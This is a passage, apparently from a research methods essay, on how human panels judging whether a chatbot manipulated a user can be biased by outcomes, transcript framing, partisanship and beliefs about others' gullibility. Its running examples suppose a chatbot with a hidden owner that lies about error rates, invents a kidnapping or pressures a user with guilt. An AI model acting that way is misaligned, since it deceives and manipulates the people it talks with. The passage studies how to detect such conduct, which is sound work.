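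(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 1/3.

Her suspicion should rise from 20% to 33%, and there is nothing biased about that.

The argument holds only if, first, the outcome is more common after a bad conversation than after a good one and, second, the assessor is missing information about the conversation that the outcome can partly supply. Regret may meet the first condition, but the brother's arrest does not, because the software would have made the same mistake however the chatbot had argued. If the assessor has the full transcript, the fact-check and the instructions, the second condition is mostly unmet, and even regret can add little about what the chatbot did.

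Baron and Hershey make the second condition central. They allow that a judge can learn something from an outcome about what the decision-maker knew, so they count its influence as a bias only when the judge already has all the relevant information. Their roulette gambles are the best evidence that people make a real mistake. Everyone knew that the chance of winning was 80%, so a loss was no evidence about the quality of the choice, yet it lowered the rating by 14 points.

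The side-by-side experiment is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. People who read only the fatal ending may have inferred that the river had shown signs of danger that the story left out. Those who saw both endings could tell that the farmers' situations were identical, so they had no reason to infer this. The expert's estimate would remove the effect of such an inference as well as that of a bias. Kneer and Skoczeń favour bias, but both explanations fit much of what they found.

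In a panel study, knowing the outcome helps assessors most when the record has gaps. If they have only the widower's last conversation with his companion chatbot, his £2,000 gift to the campaign gives them a reason to ask for the earlier ones.

Outcomes are also more informative in a series than individually. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where each draw gives some evidence of the proportion of red cards. If 9% of one chatbot's users regret their votes and 3% of another's do, researchers have a reason to examine the first chatbot, if the two groups of users are otherwise similar. They can make this comparison without telling any assessor how a particular conversation turned out.

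Assessors need to know what happened to answer some questions, such as whether there was significant harm under the EU's AI Act or whether the result was equitable under California's definition of undue influence. These questions need a separate place on the form.

### A blinding check

Researchers can measure how much knowing the outcome affects their own panel. Suppose they have 200 transcripts and ten assessors. Each assessor rates half of the transcripts with the outcome hidden and the other half with a harmful outcome added, such as a wrongful arrest after a vote for the cameras. Five assessors rate each transcript without the outcome, and the other five rate it with the outcome. An unusually strict assessor therefore affects both sets of verdicts.

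The researchers also make up the outcomes and attach one to every transcript, good or bad, so an outcome carries no information about how the chatbot behaved.

When the outcome is hidden, a majority of assessors judge the influence legitimate in 140 of the 200 transcripts (70%). When the same transcripts are shown with the harmful outcome, this falls to 116 (58%), a net drop of about one sixth.

Two groups of five assessors would reach different verdicts on some transcripts even if both saw the same material. Suppose that 34 transcripts pass only when the outcome is hidden and 10 pass only when it is shown. Ordinary disagreement could explain the 10, and perhaps a similar number of the 34, but not the difference of 24. If the transcripts are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the drop in the pass rate runs from about 6 to 18 percentage points.

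A drop of this size could produce a false ranking of chatbots. Imagine two chatbots that behave equally well, so that 70% of each one's conversations pass when the outcome is hidden. The first has many users in a city where the cameras are faulty, and harmful outcomes appear in half of its files. The second has harmful outcomes in a tenth of its files. If the other files pass at the usual rate, the pass rates are

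- first chatbot: 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 70% = 64%
- second chatbot: 0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 70% = 68.8%

The first chatbot would look almost five points worse because of where its users live.

The assessors could object that they could not have known the outcomes were invented, and that a real arrest might have been useful evidence. To test this, researchers can finish by showing them a few transcripts, each with a harmful and a harmless ending side by side. If most assessors give both versions the same verdict, they do not believe the ending should affect their verdict. The researchers should then tell them that the outcomes were invented.

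It would also help to add the opposite case to the check: a bad conversation with a good outcome. Assessors might judge a chatbot that lies about error rates less harshly if they learn that the cameras later found a lost child.

### The camera and the voice

Even when the outcome is hidden, the rest of the file can bias assessors. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter showed this with recordings of police interrogations, which courts use to decide whether a suspect confessed freely. In a 1986 experiment, he and Irvine filmed a staged interrogation from three angles. Viewers judged the confession least coerced when the camera showed mainly the suspect, most coerced when it showed mainly the detective, and in between when both were equally visible. A common explanation is that people see whoever holds their attention as the cause of what happens.

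In *Evaluating Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter, Diamond and colleagues (2007) showed recordings to judges and to police officers who conducted interrogations. Despite their professional experience, both groups considered a confession more voluntary when the camera pointed at the suspect, as lay viewers did. Lassiter usually recommends filming the suspect and the interrogator equally, which is easier than training viewers to correct for the angle.

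Editing a transcript might affect assessors' judgments much as camera angle does in a video. If they see mostly the user's messages, in which she raises objections and then accepts the figures, she may seem to have persuaded herself. The chatbot may seem to have persuaded her if a researcher has highlighted its persuasive lines in the same conversation. This is a guess based on the interrogation studies, but it is easy to show both sides in full and in the same type.

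When participants speak to the chatbot, researchers must also decide whether assessors should listen to the conversation or read it. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi‑Speaker Dialogue*. They used synthetic voices to turn 100 film dialogues into speech. Earlier annotators had labelled these dialogues as manipulative or not from the text. Eight student volunteers then labelled dialogues as text and as audio.

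The annotators agreed less about audio (0.422) than about text (0.526) on one measure, but about equally on another (0.514 and 0.513). Both measures cover only the four annotators who agreed most in each format, and these were not the same four, so the evidence that annotators agreed less about audio is weak.

The comparison with the original labels is clearer. The majority verdict matched them for 72 of the 100 dialogues in text but only 56 in audio, where random guessing would have matched about 50. Most of the drop in audio came from false alarms. Of the 50 dialogues originally labelled "not manipulative", annotators called 9 manipulative when they read them and 22 when they listened.

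The listeners were not necessarily wrong. The original labels came from text, which gives readers an advantage, and tone of voice can turn a harmless sentence into a threat. But the software produced each line separately, so some of the tone may have been accidental. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic speech may not fully reflect human speech. This is less of a problem for research on voice chatbots, since the participant also heard a synthetic voice.

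If the participant heard audio, assessors should get the recording. A second group could read the transcript instead, so that researchers can tell whether assessors object to the words or the voice. Researchers should not generate audio for a text conversation, because that would add a tone the participant never heard.

### An order of disclosure

The safest arrangement is to release the file in stages and lock the assessor's answers at each one:

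1. She reads the full transcript, or hears the recording, and marks any manipulative cues and signs of pressure.
2. She sees the fact-check and marks any false claims that mattered.
3. She sees the chatbot's instructions and learns who owns it. She judges any concealment and then decides whether the influence was legitimate. This is her official verdict.
4. She sees the ratings of 35 and 60. If the study asks her to predict the user's endorsement, she does it here, because she has to know what change the user would be endorsing.
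5. She learns what happened later, assesses the harm, and says whether she would now change her verdict and why.

The first three stages contain only what was already true during the conversation, so luck cannot affect the official verdict. The last stage still lets an assessor use the outcome as evidence. For example, she might write that the gift made her suspect pressure in earlier conversations, and researchers can then look for those conversations. If she writes only that the result was terrible, the official verdict should stand.

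Some lawyers have proposed a similar arrangement for trials, in which jurors would decide on negligence before they learn about the accident. Kamin and Rachlinski think this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but that it would be enormously difficult because jurors would probably guess that something had gone wrong. Panel researchers have an easier task because they can include conversations that changed nobody's mind and had no bad consequences, and tell assessors that the set is mixed.

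If each of the four later stages takes two minutes, staging adds about 133 hours of paid work per 1,000 ratings. A cheaper version has two stages, one for everything that was true during the conversation and one for everything that came afterwards. But assessors would then know about the hidden instructions when they read the transcript, and might see tactics in innocent remarks.

Assessors may also become attached to their early answers. An assessor who praised the chatbot's calm tone in the first stage could be slow to object when she learns in the third who owns it. Researchers can check for this by giving a few assessors the first three stages at once and comparing their verdicts with those of the other assessors.

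Finally, some transcripts reveal the outcome themselves. If the user's last message says that she has just given her savings to the campaign, an assessor will know about the gift from the first stage. Researchers could cut that message, but they would also cut the chatbot's reply, which the panel needs to see if the chatbot asked for more.

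## Assessors who take sides on the topic

Researchers can hide what happened after a conversation much more easily than what it was about. An assessor of the facial recognition transcript learns from the first message that it concerns police cameras, and she may already have a strong opinion on them. Myside bias is the tendency to judge arguments or influence more leniently when they favour one's own position.

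If she supports the cameras, her opinion could affect her verdict in several ways. She may feel that little can have gone wrong, since the user ended up with a sensible view. She may trust the source, as respondents did in Niker and colleagues' study when an influencer shared their outlook. She may check the chatbot's arguments less strictly than she would check the other side's. Or she may interpret the same words differently from an opponent of the cameras, seeing the question about the missing boy's parents as a fair reminder rather than a guilt trip.

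Vallone, Ross and Lepper, in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, describe an earlier experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, which gave mixed results on whether it deters crime. Both groups could see the studies' weaknesses, but held them against a study only when they disliked its result. The two sides ended up further apart than they had started.

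### One nudge for food stamps and for tax breaks

The experiments closest to a panel's task concern nudges, which steer people's choices without restricting them or changing the financial incentives much. An example is automatically enrolling employees in a pension plan they can leave. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) gave 462 American adults neutral descriptions of five nudges and illustrated most of them with a randomly chosen policy goal. One nudge was telling people what others in their situation do. Some participants read that it could encourage poor people to take up food stamps, and others that it could encourage rich people to claim a tax break.

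The researchers then asked participants to put the example aside and rate the nudge as a general approach to policy, including how ethical, coercive and manipulative it was. Liberals and conservatives both still approved more of a nudge if the example had served their own side's political goals.

Three further studies found the same pattern. The table shows the estimated gap in approval between the two versions, in standard deviations, for people at each end of the political scale. Every gap favours the person's own side.

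| Respondents | What differed between versions | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 US adults | Liberal or conservative policy goals | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 US adults | Whether Obama or Bush had enforced a pension law | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 48 US mayors | Teaching about safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 |

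The officials were at least as partisan as the public, although most of those in the third study had authority to affect policy directly. The result for the mayors was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.079), which is unsurprising with 48 people. The pension study's result is also fragile. The study left out 73 people who already knew about the law, and including them raises the p-value from 0.05 to 0.12.

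In the first two studies, political orientation had no reliable relation to approval when the description of a nudge mentioned no partisan goal or sponsor. People with libertarian views rated nudges lower even when the description gave no example, so some opposition was principled, but the partisan effect was roughly three times as large.

For a panel, the main weakness of this evidence is that Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged six ratings into one score. Two of the six measured only whether people supported or opposed the nudge, so readers can't tell from the table how far the "manipulative" rating moved by itself. Dekker (2024), in *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, found no effect of the source in a small Dutch experiment. The 100 participants rated an invented energy-saving campaign about equally manipulative whether it came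 from the government or an energy supplier. But they were a convenience sample, and a Dutch energy supplier probably provokes less loyalty or dislike than Obama and Bush do.

### One video and two protests

A panel might hope to avoid the problem by using descriptive items, such as "Did the chatbot repeat the point after she had rejected it?", which seem to leave little room for politics. *They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) tested this kind of judgment with a video.

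Participants acted as jurors in a case brought by protesters against the police, who had broken up their demonstration. The police claimed the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building. Everyone watched the same video, but half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic. The rest believed it showed a protest at a military recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay people from serving.

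Their answers depended on whether they sympathised with the cause. Among people who valued traditional authority and community, 39% saw the protesters blocking pedestrians at the abortion clinic and 74% saw it at the recruitment centre. Among people who valued equality and individual choice, the figures were 76% at the clinic and 45% at the recruitment centre.

*They Saw a Protest* opens by quoting Justice Scalia, who wrote for the US Supreme Court that it was happy to let a videotape "speak for itself". Assessors can disagree about a transcript, though researchers may be tempted to think it needs no interpretation. A transcript does have one advantage, because an assessor can copy out the line she objects to. If the form requires this for every cue, researchers can at least see whether two assessors disagree about what the chatbot wrote or about what to call it.

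More recent experiments on protest found a less consistent pattern. In *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action*, Reimer, Branković and colleagues (2025) asked 2,776 people in three experiments which of 25 controversial actions, such as blocking a road, were acceptable means of protest. Progressives accepted more actions when they shared the protesters' cause. Conservatives accepted somewhat more from protesters who wanted to restrict abortion than from those who opposed restrictions, but they disapproved equally of protests for and against cutting police budgets. People did not consistently favour protesters of their own class, race or gender. An assessor's bias is therefore hard to predict from her side alone, and the two sides' biases may not be symmetrical.

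Professional training may keep people's values from swaying their judgement, though perhaps only in their own field. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The public's answers followed their cultural values, as did the students' to a slightly lesser extent, but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. Yet the same judges were as divided as anyone over the risks of climate change and legalising marijuana.

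So a consumer lawyer might judge impartially whether the chatbot's silence about its owner was material, but still let her view of the cameras decide whether the question about the boy's parents was fair. This is a guess, since neither task is quite like interpreting a statute. The officials' ratings of automatic enrolment give us reason not to assume that experience of a subject is enough to make an assessor impartial.

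### News that both sides found hostile

Partisans sometimes see bias against their own side in material that a neutral person finds fairly balanced, which researchers call the hostile media effect. After militiamen massacred civilians in two Beirut refugee camps in 1982, American television covered the question of Israel's responsibility. Vallone and colleagues showed 36 minutes of this coverage to 144 Stanford students and asked them to rate its treatment of Israel from 1 (strongly biased against) to 9 (strongly biased in favour).

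| | Pro-Israeli (68 students) | Mixed or neutral (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating, where 5 is impartial | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel judged favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel judged unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |

The students disagreed partly about what a fair report would say. A student who was sure that Israel was mostly to blame would think an even-handed report was too kind to Israel. But the students also disagreed about what the programmes contained, as the last two rows show.

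Within each partisan group, students who said they knew more about the events saw more bias. People with weaker feelings about a topic seemed less prone to the effect. Vallone and colleagues had earlier failed to find it in studies of articles about the 1980 presidential election, but by then most participants no longer cared about the campaign. On a panel about facial recognition, an assessor who has never thought much about the topic may be more useful than one who follows the debate closely, as long as somebody else checks the facts.

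The comparison with news is imperfect, because a chatbot told to raise support for the cameras doesn't try to be balanced. An opponent of the cameras is right to call it one-sided, but she may also call it manipulative for that reason, while a supporter may read the same arguments as plain information.

### Partisans judging AI

Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all of the 24 language models they assessed favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). The 10,007 American participants compared the models' anonymous answers on 30 political topics and judged which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a leftward slant in nearly every model's answers, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports.

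The Democrats recognised a slant towards their own side, which is unexpected given the hostile media effect. One reason may be that they compared two answers directly, which makes a slant easier to see. Another may be that they did not know which company's model had written the answers. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and the change was largest among Republicans. The two parties may therefore have differed more over the size of the slant than its direction.

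However, the respondents judged which way an answer leaned, not whether it had changed someone's mind in an acceptable way. A Democrat can notice that a chatbot favours her side and see nothing wrong with how it argues. A language model would not necessarily be a neutral assessor either. The models tested in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning.

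### Bias or reasonable disagreement

Two assessors can reach different verdicts without either being biased, if they started with different beliefs. Suppose the chatbot says that false matches are rare but gives no source. One assessor thought beforehand that there was an 80% chance of this being true, and the other thought 20%. They agree that the chatbot would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The chance that the chatbot has just said something false is

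- for the first assessor: (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8%
- for the second assessor: (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 57%

Both have reasoned correctly, but the second has far more reason to think that the chatbot misled the user.

Assessors can also differ in their values. Richardson (2022), in *Standing up or giving up*, found that liberals rated Black Lives Matter protests as more moral than conservatives did, partly because the two groups prioritize different moral values. The difference disappeared for gun-rights protests and largely reversed for Blue Lives Matter protests, which support the police. An assessor may sincerely hold that a good cause excuses some pressure, as in the case of the interrogator and the bomb. The cause can then consistently affect the assessor's answer to "Was this acceptable?", but it should not affect the answer to "Did the chatbot put pressure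 on her?"

This explanation accounts for some of the experimental results better than others. In the protest study, a person who believed that anti-abortion protesters often block doorways had some reason to interpret ambiguous footage that way. In the nudge studies, the researchers assigned the examples at random, so the groups' earlier beliefs were similar on average. But an example can itself be evidence, because someone who learns that officials use automatic enrolment to promote tax breaks might reasonably expect other uses that she would dislike, even if the researchers tell her to ignore this one. The explanation works less well for the students' disagreement about the share of favourable references in a news programme. Their earlier beliefs about who was to blame for the massacre should not have affected their estimates much, so at least one group seems to have misperceived the coverage.

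A study could separate the two explanations by removing differences in belief between assessors. It might use an invented dispute, such as whether a fictional town should install a new kind of traffic sensor, and give every assessor the same briefing on the facts. The researchers would assign each assessor a side at random by promising a small bonus if that side wins a later vote. All the assessors would rate the same transcripts.

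Because the sides were assigned at random, the two groups would start with about the same beliefs. If assessors still passed more conversations that argued for their own side, having a side would have to be the cause. But a bonus is a weak substitute for a political conviction, so the experiment would show that taking a side can bias verdicts without measuring how much of the gap over real police cameras is bias.

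A simpler check for an ordinary panel is to compare verdicts before and after the fact-check. If supporters and opponents of the cameras disagree at first but agree once they know the true error rates, they probably differed over the facts. If they still disagree, the cause must be something else, such as bias, values or distrust of the fact-checker.

### Hiding the topic and reversing it

The nudge studies suggest the simplest remedy, which is to ask assessors about the method before revealing the topic. Researchers could describe the method in general terms: "A chatbot supports a policy with a true story about a child, then asks the user how she would explain her vote to the child's parents." Each assessor would say how acceptable this is before reading the conversation. Replacing "facial recognition" with "the policy" throughout the transcript would not hide the topic, because the missing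 boy and the false matches would still reveal it.

The general answer leaves out details that matter, such as how the user reacted, so it is more useful as a check on the verdict on the transcript than as a replacement for it. If an assessor accepts the method in general but then fails the conversation, she has to name something in the transcript that explains the change. Still, answering the general question first may not protect her later verdict. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, estimating the risk first gave people little protection.

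Tannenbaum and colleagues also recommend general criteria, such as whether a nudge is transparent, that people can set before discussing a particular policy. A panel can likewise use a rubric written by people who don't know which topics the conversations will cover.

Mirrored transcripts are a more direct test. In the mirror of the running example, the chatbot argues against the cameras and its undisclosed owner sells a rival security system. It gives accurate figures, describes a real case of a man the police arrested by mistake, and asks the user how she would explain a vote for the cameras to his children. Each assessor reads only one version, chosen at random. If supporters of the cameras pass the original more often than its mirror, and opponents do the reverse, their opinions are affecting their verdicts.

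A good mirror is hard to make, because the true facts may favour one side. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see “They Saw a Protest”*, Kahan recalls a similar difficulty in making the protest video. The team could not find stock footage that would pass for both protests, because the two groups of protesters tend to look very different. They eventually used scenes from a demonstration against the Westboro Church, and checked with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story. Researchers can check their mirrors by asking people without strong views on the cameras whether the two versions use equally strong evidence and equally pushy language.

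Researchers could also show assessors both versions side by side, which would encourage them to apply one standard to both. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest something similar for nudges. But a side-by-side comparison would no longer measure the bias, because an assessor who notices the pairing can make her answers match.

### What a balanced panel can do

Suppose that all the conversations in a study argue for the cameras. Assessors who like this conclusion call 80% of the conversations legitimate, and those who dislike it call 55% legitimate. The share of "legitimate" ratings then depends on who is on the panel:

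- equal numbers of each: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 55% = 67.5%
- four who like the conclusion for each one who dislikes it: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 55% = 75%
- one who likes it for each four who dislike it: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 55% = 60%

The panel's balance of opinion can change the result by 15 points while the chatbot's behaviour stays the same. A panel of five can't be exactly balanced, and a three-to-two split gives 70% or 65%, depending on which side has the majority. A representative sample may not be balanced either. If 70% of the public likes the cameras, such a sample would give 72.5%, so researchers have to choose between equal sides and the public's actual mixture.

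A balanced panel is most useful for comparing chatbots that argue for different conclusions. A second chatbot might argue against the cameras in exactly mirrored conversations, with assessors favouring their own side by the same amount as before. A panel with four supporters of the cameras for every opponent would then give the first chatbot 75% and the second 60%, although the two behave equally well. A balanced panel would give both 67.5%.

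Balancing the panel works only if the two sides' biases are equal and opposite, and Reimer and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that. Suppose the supporters pass 80% of conversations that favour the cameras and 55% of those against, while the opponents pass 60% of both. A balanced panel would give the first chatbot 70% and the second 57.5%, so a false difference would remain.

Balancing the panel also doesn't establish that 67.5% is the right figure for either chatbot. If the supporters are too lenient and the opponents are judging correctly, the right figure is 55%. If the opponents are objecting to anything that favours the cameras, it may be 80%. If both groups have overlooked the same false statistic, it could be far below 55%. The balanced panel gives 67.5% in all three cases, so readers can't tell from the average which assessors are mistaken.

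For example, among the students who watched the Beirut coverage, the midpoint between the two partisan groups' ratings was 4.8, almost exactly impartial. The neutral students gave the coverage 3.8, much closer to the pro-Israeli group's rating. The neutral students were not necessarily right, but a balanced panel of partisans would have called the coverage fair when most of them apparently thought it leaned against Israel.

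### Adjusting the ratings

If the panel is already unbalanced, researchers can adjust for it statistically. Reimer and colleagues used a model that separates how accepting a person is from how acceptable an action is. Adapted to a panel, it could include a term for the assessor's side:

P(legitimate) = logit⁻¹[αᵢ(θⱼ + βᵢ + γsᵢⱼ)]

Here βᵢ is how acceptable conversation i is, θⱼ is how lenient assessor j is, and αᵢ is how sharply the conversation divides lenient assessors from strict ones. The added term sᵢⱼ is 1 if the assessor likes the conclusion, −1 if she dislikes it and 0 if she has no view, and γ is the size of the bias. The function logit⁻¹ turns the result into a probability.

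With the 80% and 55% figures, and everything else equal, γ is about 0.59. Setting s to 0, which is supposed to represent an assessor with no view, gives a pass rate of about 69%. This is close to 67.5%, the average of the two figures, only because the model assumes that an assessor with no view stands halfway between the sides. Recruiting some people who have no view would test that assumption.

The model also requires conversations that argue for both sides. If every transcript favours the cameras, researchers cannot tell whether the cameras' supporters are biased or just lenient in general. Researchers also need to know each assessor's position, and the best time to ask is at recruitment, among questions about many other issues. Asking just before assessors read the transcript would remind them which side they are on, and asking afterwards would measure a view that the chatbot may have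 changed.

The clear-cut test transcripts that help to compare lay and expert panels can also help researchers work out which side is mistaken, which neither adjustment nor balance can do. In some transcripts, the chatbot would invent a kidnapping, and in others it would only answer questions accurately. If supporters of the cameras pass 40% of the conversations with an invented kidnapping and opponents pass 5%, while both pass nearly all the accurate ones, the supporters are too lenient about fabrication that helps their side. If the opponents instead fail a third of the accurate conversations, researchers have no more reason to trust the opponents' 55% than the supporters' 80%.

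## Assessors' belief that other people are easily influenced

An assessor who has no opinion on facial recognition may still believe that most people who talk to chatbots are easily swayed. She might read the question about the missing boy's parents, think that it would never have worked on her, and assume that it worked on the user. She may therefore see manipulation in conversations that contain little of it.

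### The third-person effect

The third-person effect is the belief that a message influences other people more than oneself. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named it in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He added that people sometimes act on this belief, so a message can have consequences even if it changes nobody's mind. Calvert warns in the *Wake Forest Law Review* that lawmakers who overlook the effect might censor fake news unnecessarily.

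Researchers usually measure the effect by asking two questions, such as "How much would this advertisement influence you?" and "How much would it influence other people?" They subtract the first answer from the second, and a positive difference is a third-person effect.

The gap is large and appears reliably. Sun, Pan and Shen's meta-analysis, *Understanding the third-person perception* (2008), combined 372 results from 106 studies and found that differences in research procedure did not affect the gap. An earlier meta-analysis of 32 studies, published in 2000, found larger gaps in non-random samples and among college students, perhaps because students think they are smarter than other people. Crowd workers are also a non-random sample, so a panel of them might show a larger gap than the general public would.

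One common explanation is that the belief is flattering, because few people like to think that a beer advertisement can influence them. If this is right, people should think they are more influenced than others when being influenced is admirable, as with an advertisement that urges parents to spend more time with their children. Researchers call this reversal the first-person effect.

Sun, Pan and Shen did not find a clear reversal. In *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024) suspected that the mixture of messages had hidden it. For example, someone who agrees with a rap song's plea against violence may dislike rap, and so report that the song has little effect on her. The researchers therefore reanalysed only the results for advertisements, which all aim to persuade. The table shows the average gaps, measured in standard deviations.

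| Desirability of being influenced | All messages | Advertisements only |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Unclear | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Desirable | −0.17, not significant | −0.47 |

The figure of −0.47 comes from only seven results. Moser and colleagues also analyzed 33 results for public service announcements from a different meta-analysis and found a gap of −0.16, after excluding studies they considered unsuitable. The first-person effect is probably real, but it is smaller and less certain than the third-person effect.

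Whether a chatbot's case for police cameras seems desirable depends on the reader, so the gap may too. *This unfavorable poll result for my candidate doesn't affect me but others* describes a study of political advertisements that found a third-person effect only among people likely to dislike the advertisement, such as conservatives reading one from a Democrat. In another study, people with negative attitudes to nuclear power thought that campaigns about it would affect others more than themselves. An opponent of the cameras might likewise think that other people are easily fooled by such arguments, while a supporter might think that the arguments would persuade any sensible person, including herself. Some of what looks like myside bias in a panel could therefore come from different beliefs about how the user was persuaded.

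Most of this research asked about "other people" in general, whereas an assessor reads what one person wrote. This may help her, because the gap tends to grow with social distance, according to the review in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements*. A user who raises careful objections about false matches may seem less gullible than an unnamed member of the public, but we can't assume that the effect disappears.

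### Which answer is wrong

If assessors and participants come from the same population, the assessors can't all be harder to influence than the average participant. A positive average gap therefore means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Davison asked, in a passage that Monck quotes on his blog, whether people overestimate effects on others or underestimate effects on themselves.

*Right about others, wrong about ourselves* (Douglas and Sutton, 2004) reports three studies that measured attitudes before and after persuasion and compared them with people's later estimates of what they and others had thought beforehand. People underestimated how far their own attitudes had changed or would change, but did not overestimate the change in others. Their underestimation of their own change fits Wolfe and Williams's finding that people misremember their earlier beliefs as closer to their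 current ones.

People's predictions about themselves are also unreliable in other areas. An article in The Psychologist describes studies in which people predicted how they and their peers would behave when there was a right thing to do. They were far too optimistic about themselves and predicted their peers' behaviour more accurately.

When an assessor thinks the user moved much further than she would have, she may be right about the user but overestimating her own resistance. If she treats that resistance as normal, an ordinary shift will look suspicious.

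People also seem to estimate effects on others differently from effects on themselves. McLeod, Detenber and Eveland, in *Behind the third-person effect*, found that people judge effects on others by a simple rule that more exposure means more effect, but take more conditions into account when judging effects on themselves. An assessor reading a transcript this way might assume that each extra message from the chatbot pushed the user further, while supposing that she herself would have weighed each one on its merits.

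### Beliefs about other people and AI

Surveys about AI have had mixed results. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 people in the US about ChatGPT. Respondents expected to benefit more than others from its positive influence, a first-person effect. They also thought they could use it more critically, ethically and efficiently than other people. This second gap depended on how much they believed they knew about ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew. An assessor's confidence that she understands chatbots is therefore a poor reason to trust her opinion of how well the user coped with one.

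*We Are Equally Vulnerable* (Fu and Li, 2026) collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that people recognised they were easily influenced by it themselves. People can admit that AI-generated content could mislead them and still see others as more vulnerable, as participants did in *Between Concern and Epistemic Vigilance*, a study in three countries. An assessor who says "I could have fallen for this too" may likewise think that the user was easier to fool.

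People also expect others to behave worse with AI. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, asked representative samples about tools that alter a person's text, voice or video image. In the US sample of 765, people rated others' likelihood of using such tools at 71 out of 100 and their own at 40. How acceptable they considered the tools was also much more closely related to their own expected use than to the use they expected of others.

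The US study asked different groups about themselves and about other people, so the gap did not come from people comparing their own two answers. The study also asked how people would use AI, and someone can expect others to use it irresponsibly without thinking that a chatbot could easily change their minds.

Osman's *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness* compares judgments about people in general with judgments about oneself. In its three studies, people rated how far several real-world settings involved manipulation without awareness. The 222 people in the first study took a general view, and suspected research and therapy most often. In the other two studies, 377 and 283 people considered situations they had experienced themselves, and suspected media and marketing most often. Age, education and political affiliation made no substantive difference. The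 general and personal views came from different samples, which makes the comparison less certain. An assessor may suspect different conversations depending on whether she considers people in general or her own experience.

An assessor who marks a cue may also be less willing to say that the user decided freely if she imagines being the user. Lay people often think that someone can be manipulated and still choose freely. *Impact of personalizing experiences of manipulation outside of awareness on autonomy* (2024) found that this view weakened as the researchers put more stress on the respondents themselves having been manipulated. Judgments of manipulation were then more strongly associated with judgments of less free will.

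### From a belief to a verdict

None of these surveys asked anyone to judge whether a particular change of mind was legitimate. Believing that people are easily influenced does not by itself imply that a chatbot did anything wrong. An assessor who had read the transcript and knew that the user's support rose might get there by reasoning like this:

1. This conversation would have moved me by about 5 points.
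2. It moved her much further.
3. Good reasons would have moved us both by about the same amount.
4. Something other than good reasons must have moved her, so the chatbot manipulated her.

Douglas and Sutton found that people underestimate their own changes of mind, which makes the first step doubtful. The second may be an overestimate. The third is often false even when the first two are true. The user's main objection to the cameras was false matches, so accurate error rates gave her a strong reason to change her view. An assessor who already knew the error rates, or who objects to the cameras for another reason, would have had less reason to change hers.

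The argument also fails to distinguish two possible mistakes. An assessor overestimates the effect if she thinks the user went from 35 to 80. She misjudges the method if she correctly guesses 60 but attributes most of the change to the question about the boy's parents, when the error rates caused most of it. Correcting her estimate of the effect would not correct her view of the method, and it might not change her verdict.

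A low opinion of other people could also make an assessor more lenient. If she thinks the user was foolish to trust a chatbot, she may blame the user and pass the conversation. Chung and colleagues found that the more people rated their own skill with ChatGPT above others', the less they supported government regulation and the more they supported programmes to teach people how to use it. In Fu and Li's survey, people who saw larger effects of AI misinformation were more inclined towards corrective action, but not towards restrictions.

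*Is the Third-Person Effect Real* (2016), however, reanalysed 13 studies of older media with 6,414 people and found that support for censorship depended more on the effect people presumed a message had on others than on the gap between that effect and the one they presumed it had on themselves. So someone who thinks violent films strongly affect everybody, herself included, may still want to censor them.

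For *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, Zhang (2023) surveyed 544 students and 727 other adults in the US. People were more likely to support censoring sexual, alcoholic and violent content if they thought it harmed others. But when the questions concerned offence, support depended most on how much the content offended the respondents themselves. An assessor might similarly fail a conversation because the chatbot's tone irritates her, then explain her verdict by saying that the user was vulnerable. Researchers can ask her separately how much the messages bothered her.

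These surveys show only correlations, and they measure support for censorship, not judgments of individual conversations. No study appears to have used transcripts to test whether assessors who think others are easily influenced are more likely to judge a change of mind illegitimate.

### Two questions about the shift from 35 to 60

A panel study can run this test itself with two extra questions. After an assessor has locked in her official verdict, but before she learns that the user ended at 60, the researchers tell her that the user started at 35. They then ask:

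- If you had started at 35, what score would you have given after this conversation?
- What score do you think she gave?

If assessors started from their own views, someone who already supported the cameras at 90 could move up by only 10 points, however persuasive the chatbot was. Giving everyone the same starting point avoids this problem, but it requires assessors to imagine holding a view they may never have held.

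The table shows invented answers from four assessors. The gap is the guess about the participant minus the prediction about oneself.

| Assessor | Predicted score for herself | Guess about the participant | Gap | Error about the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 40 | 20 too high |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | None |
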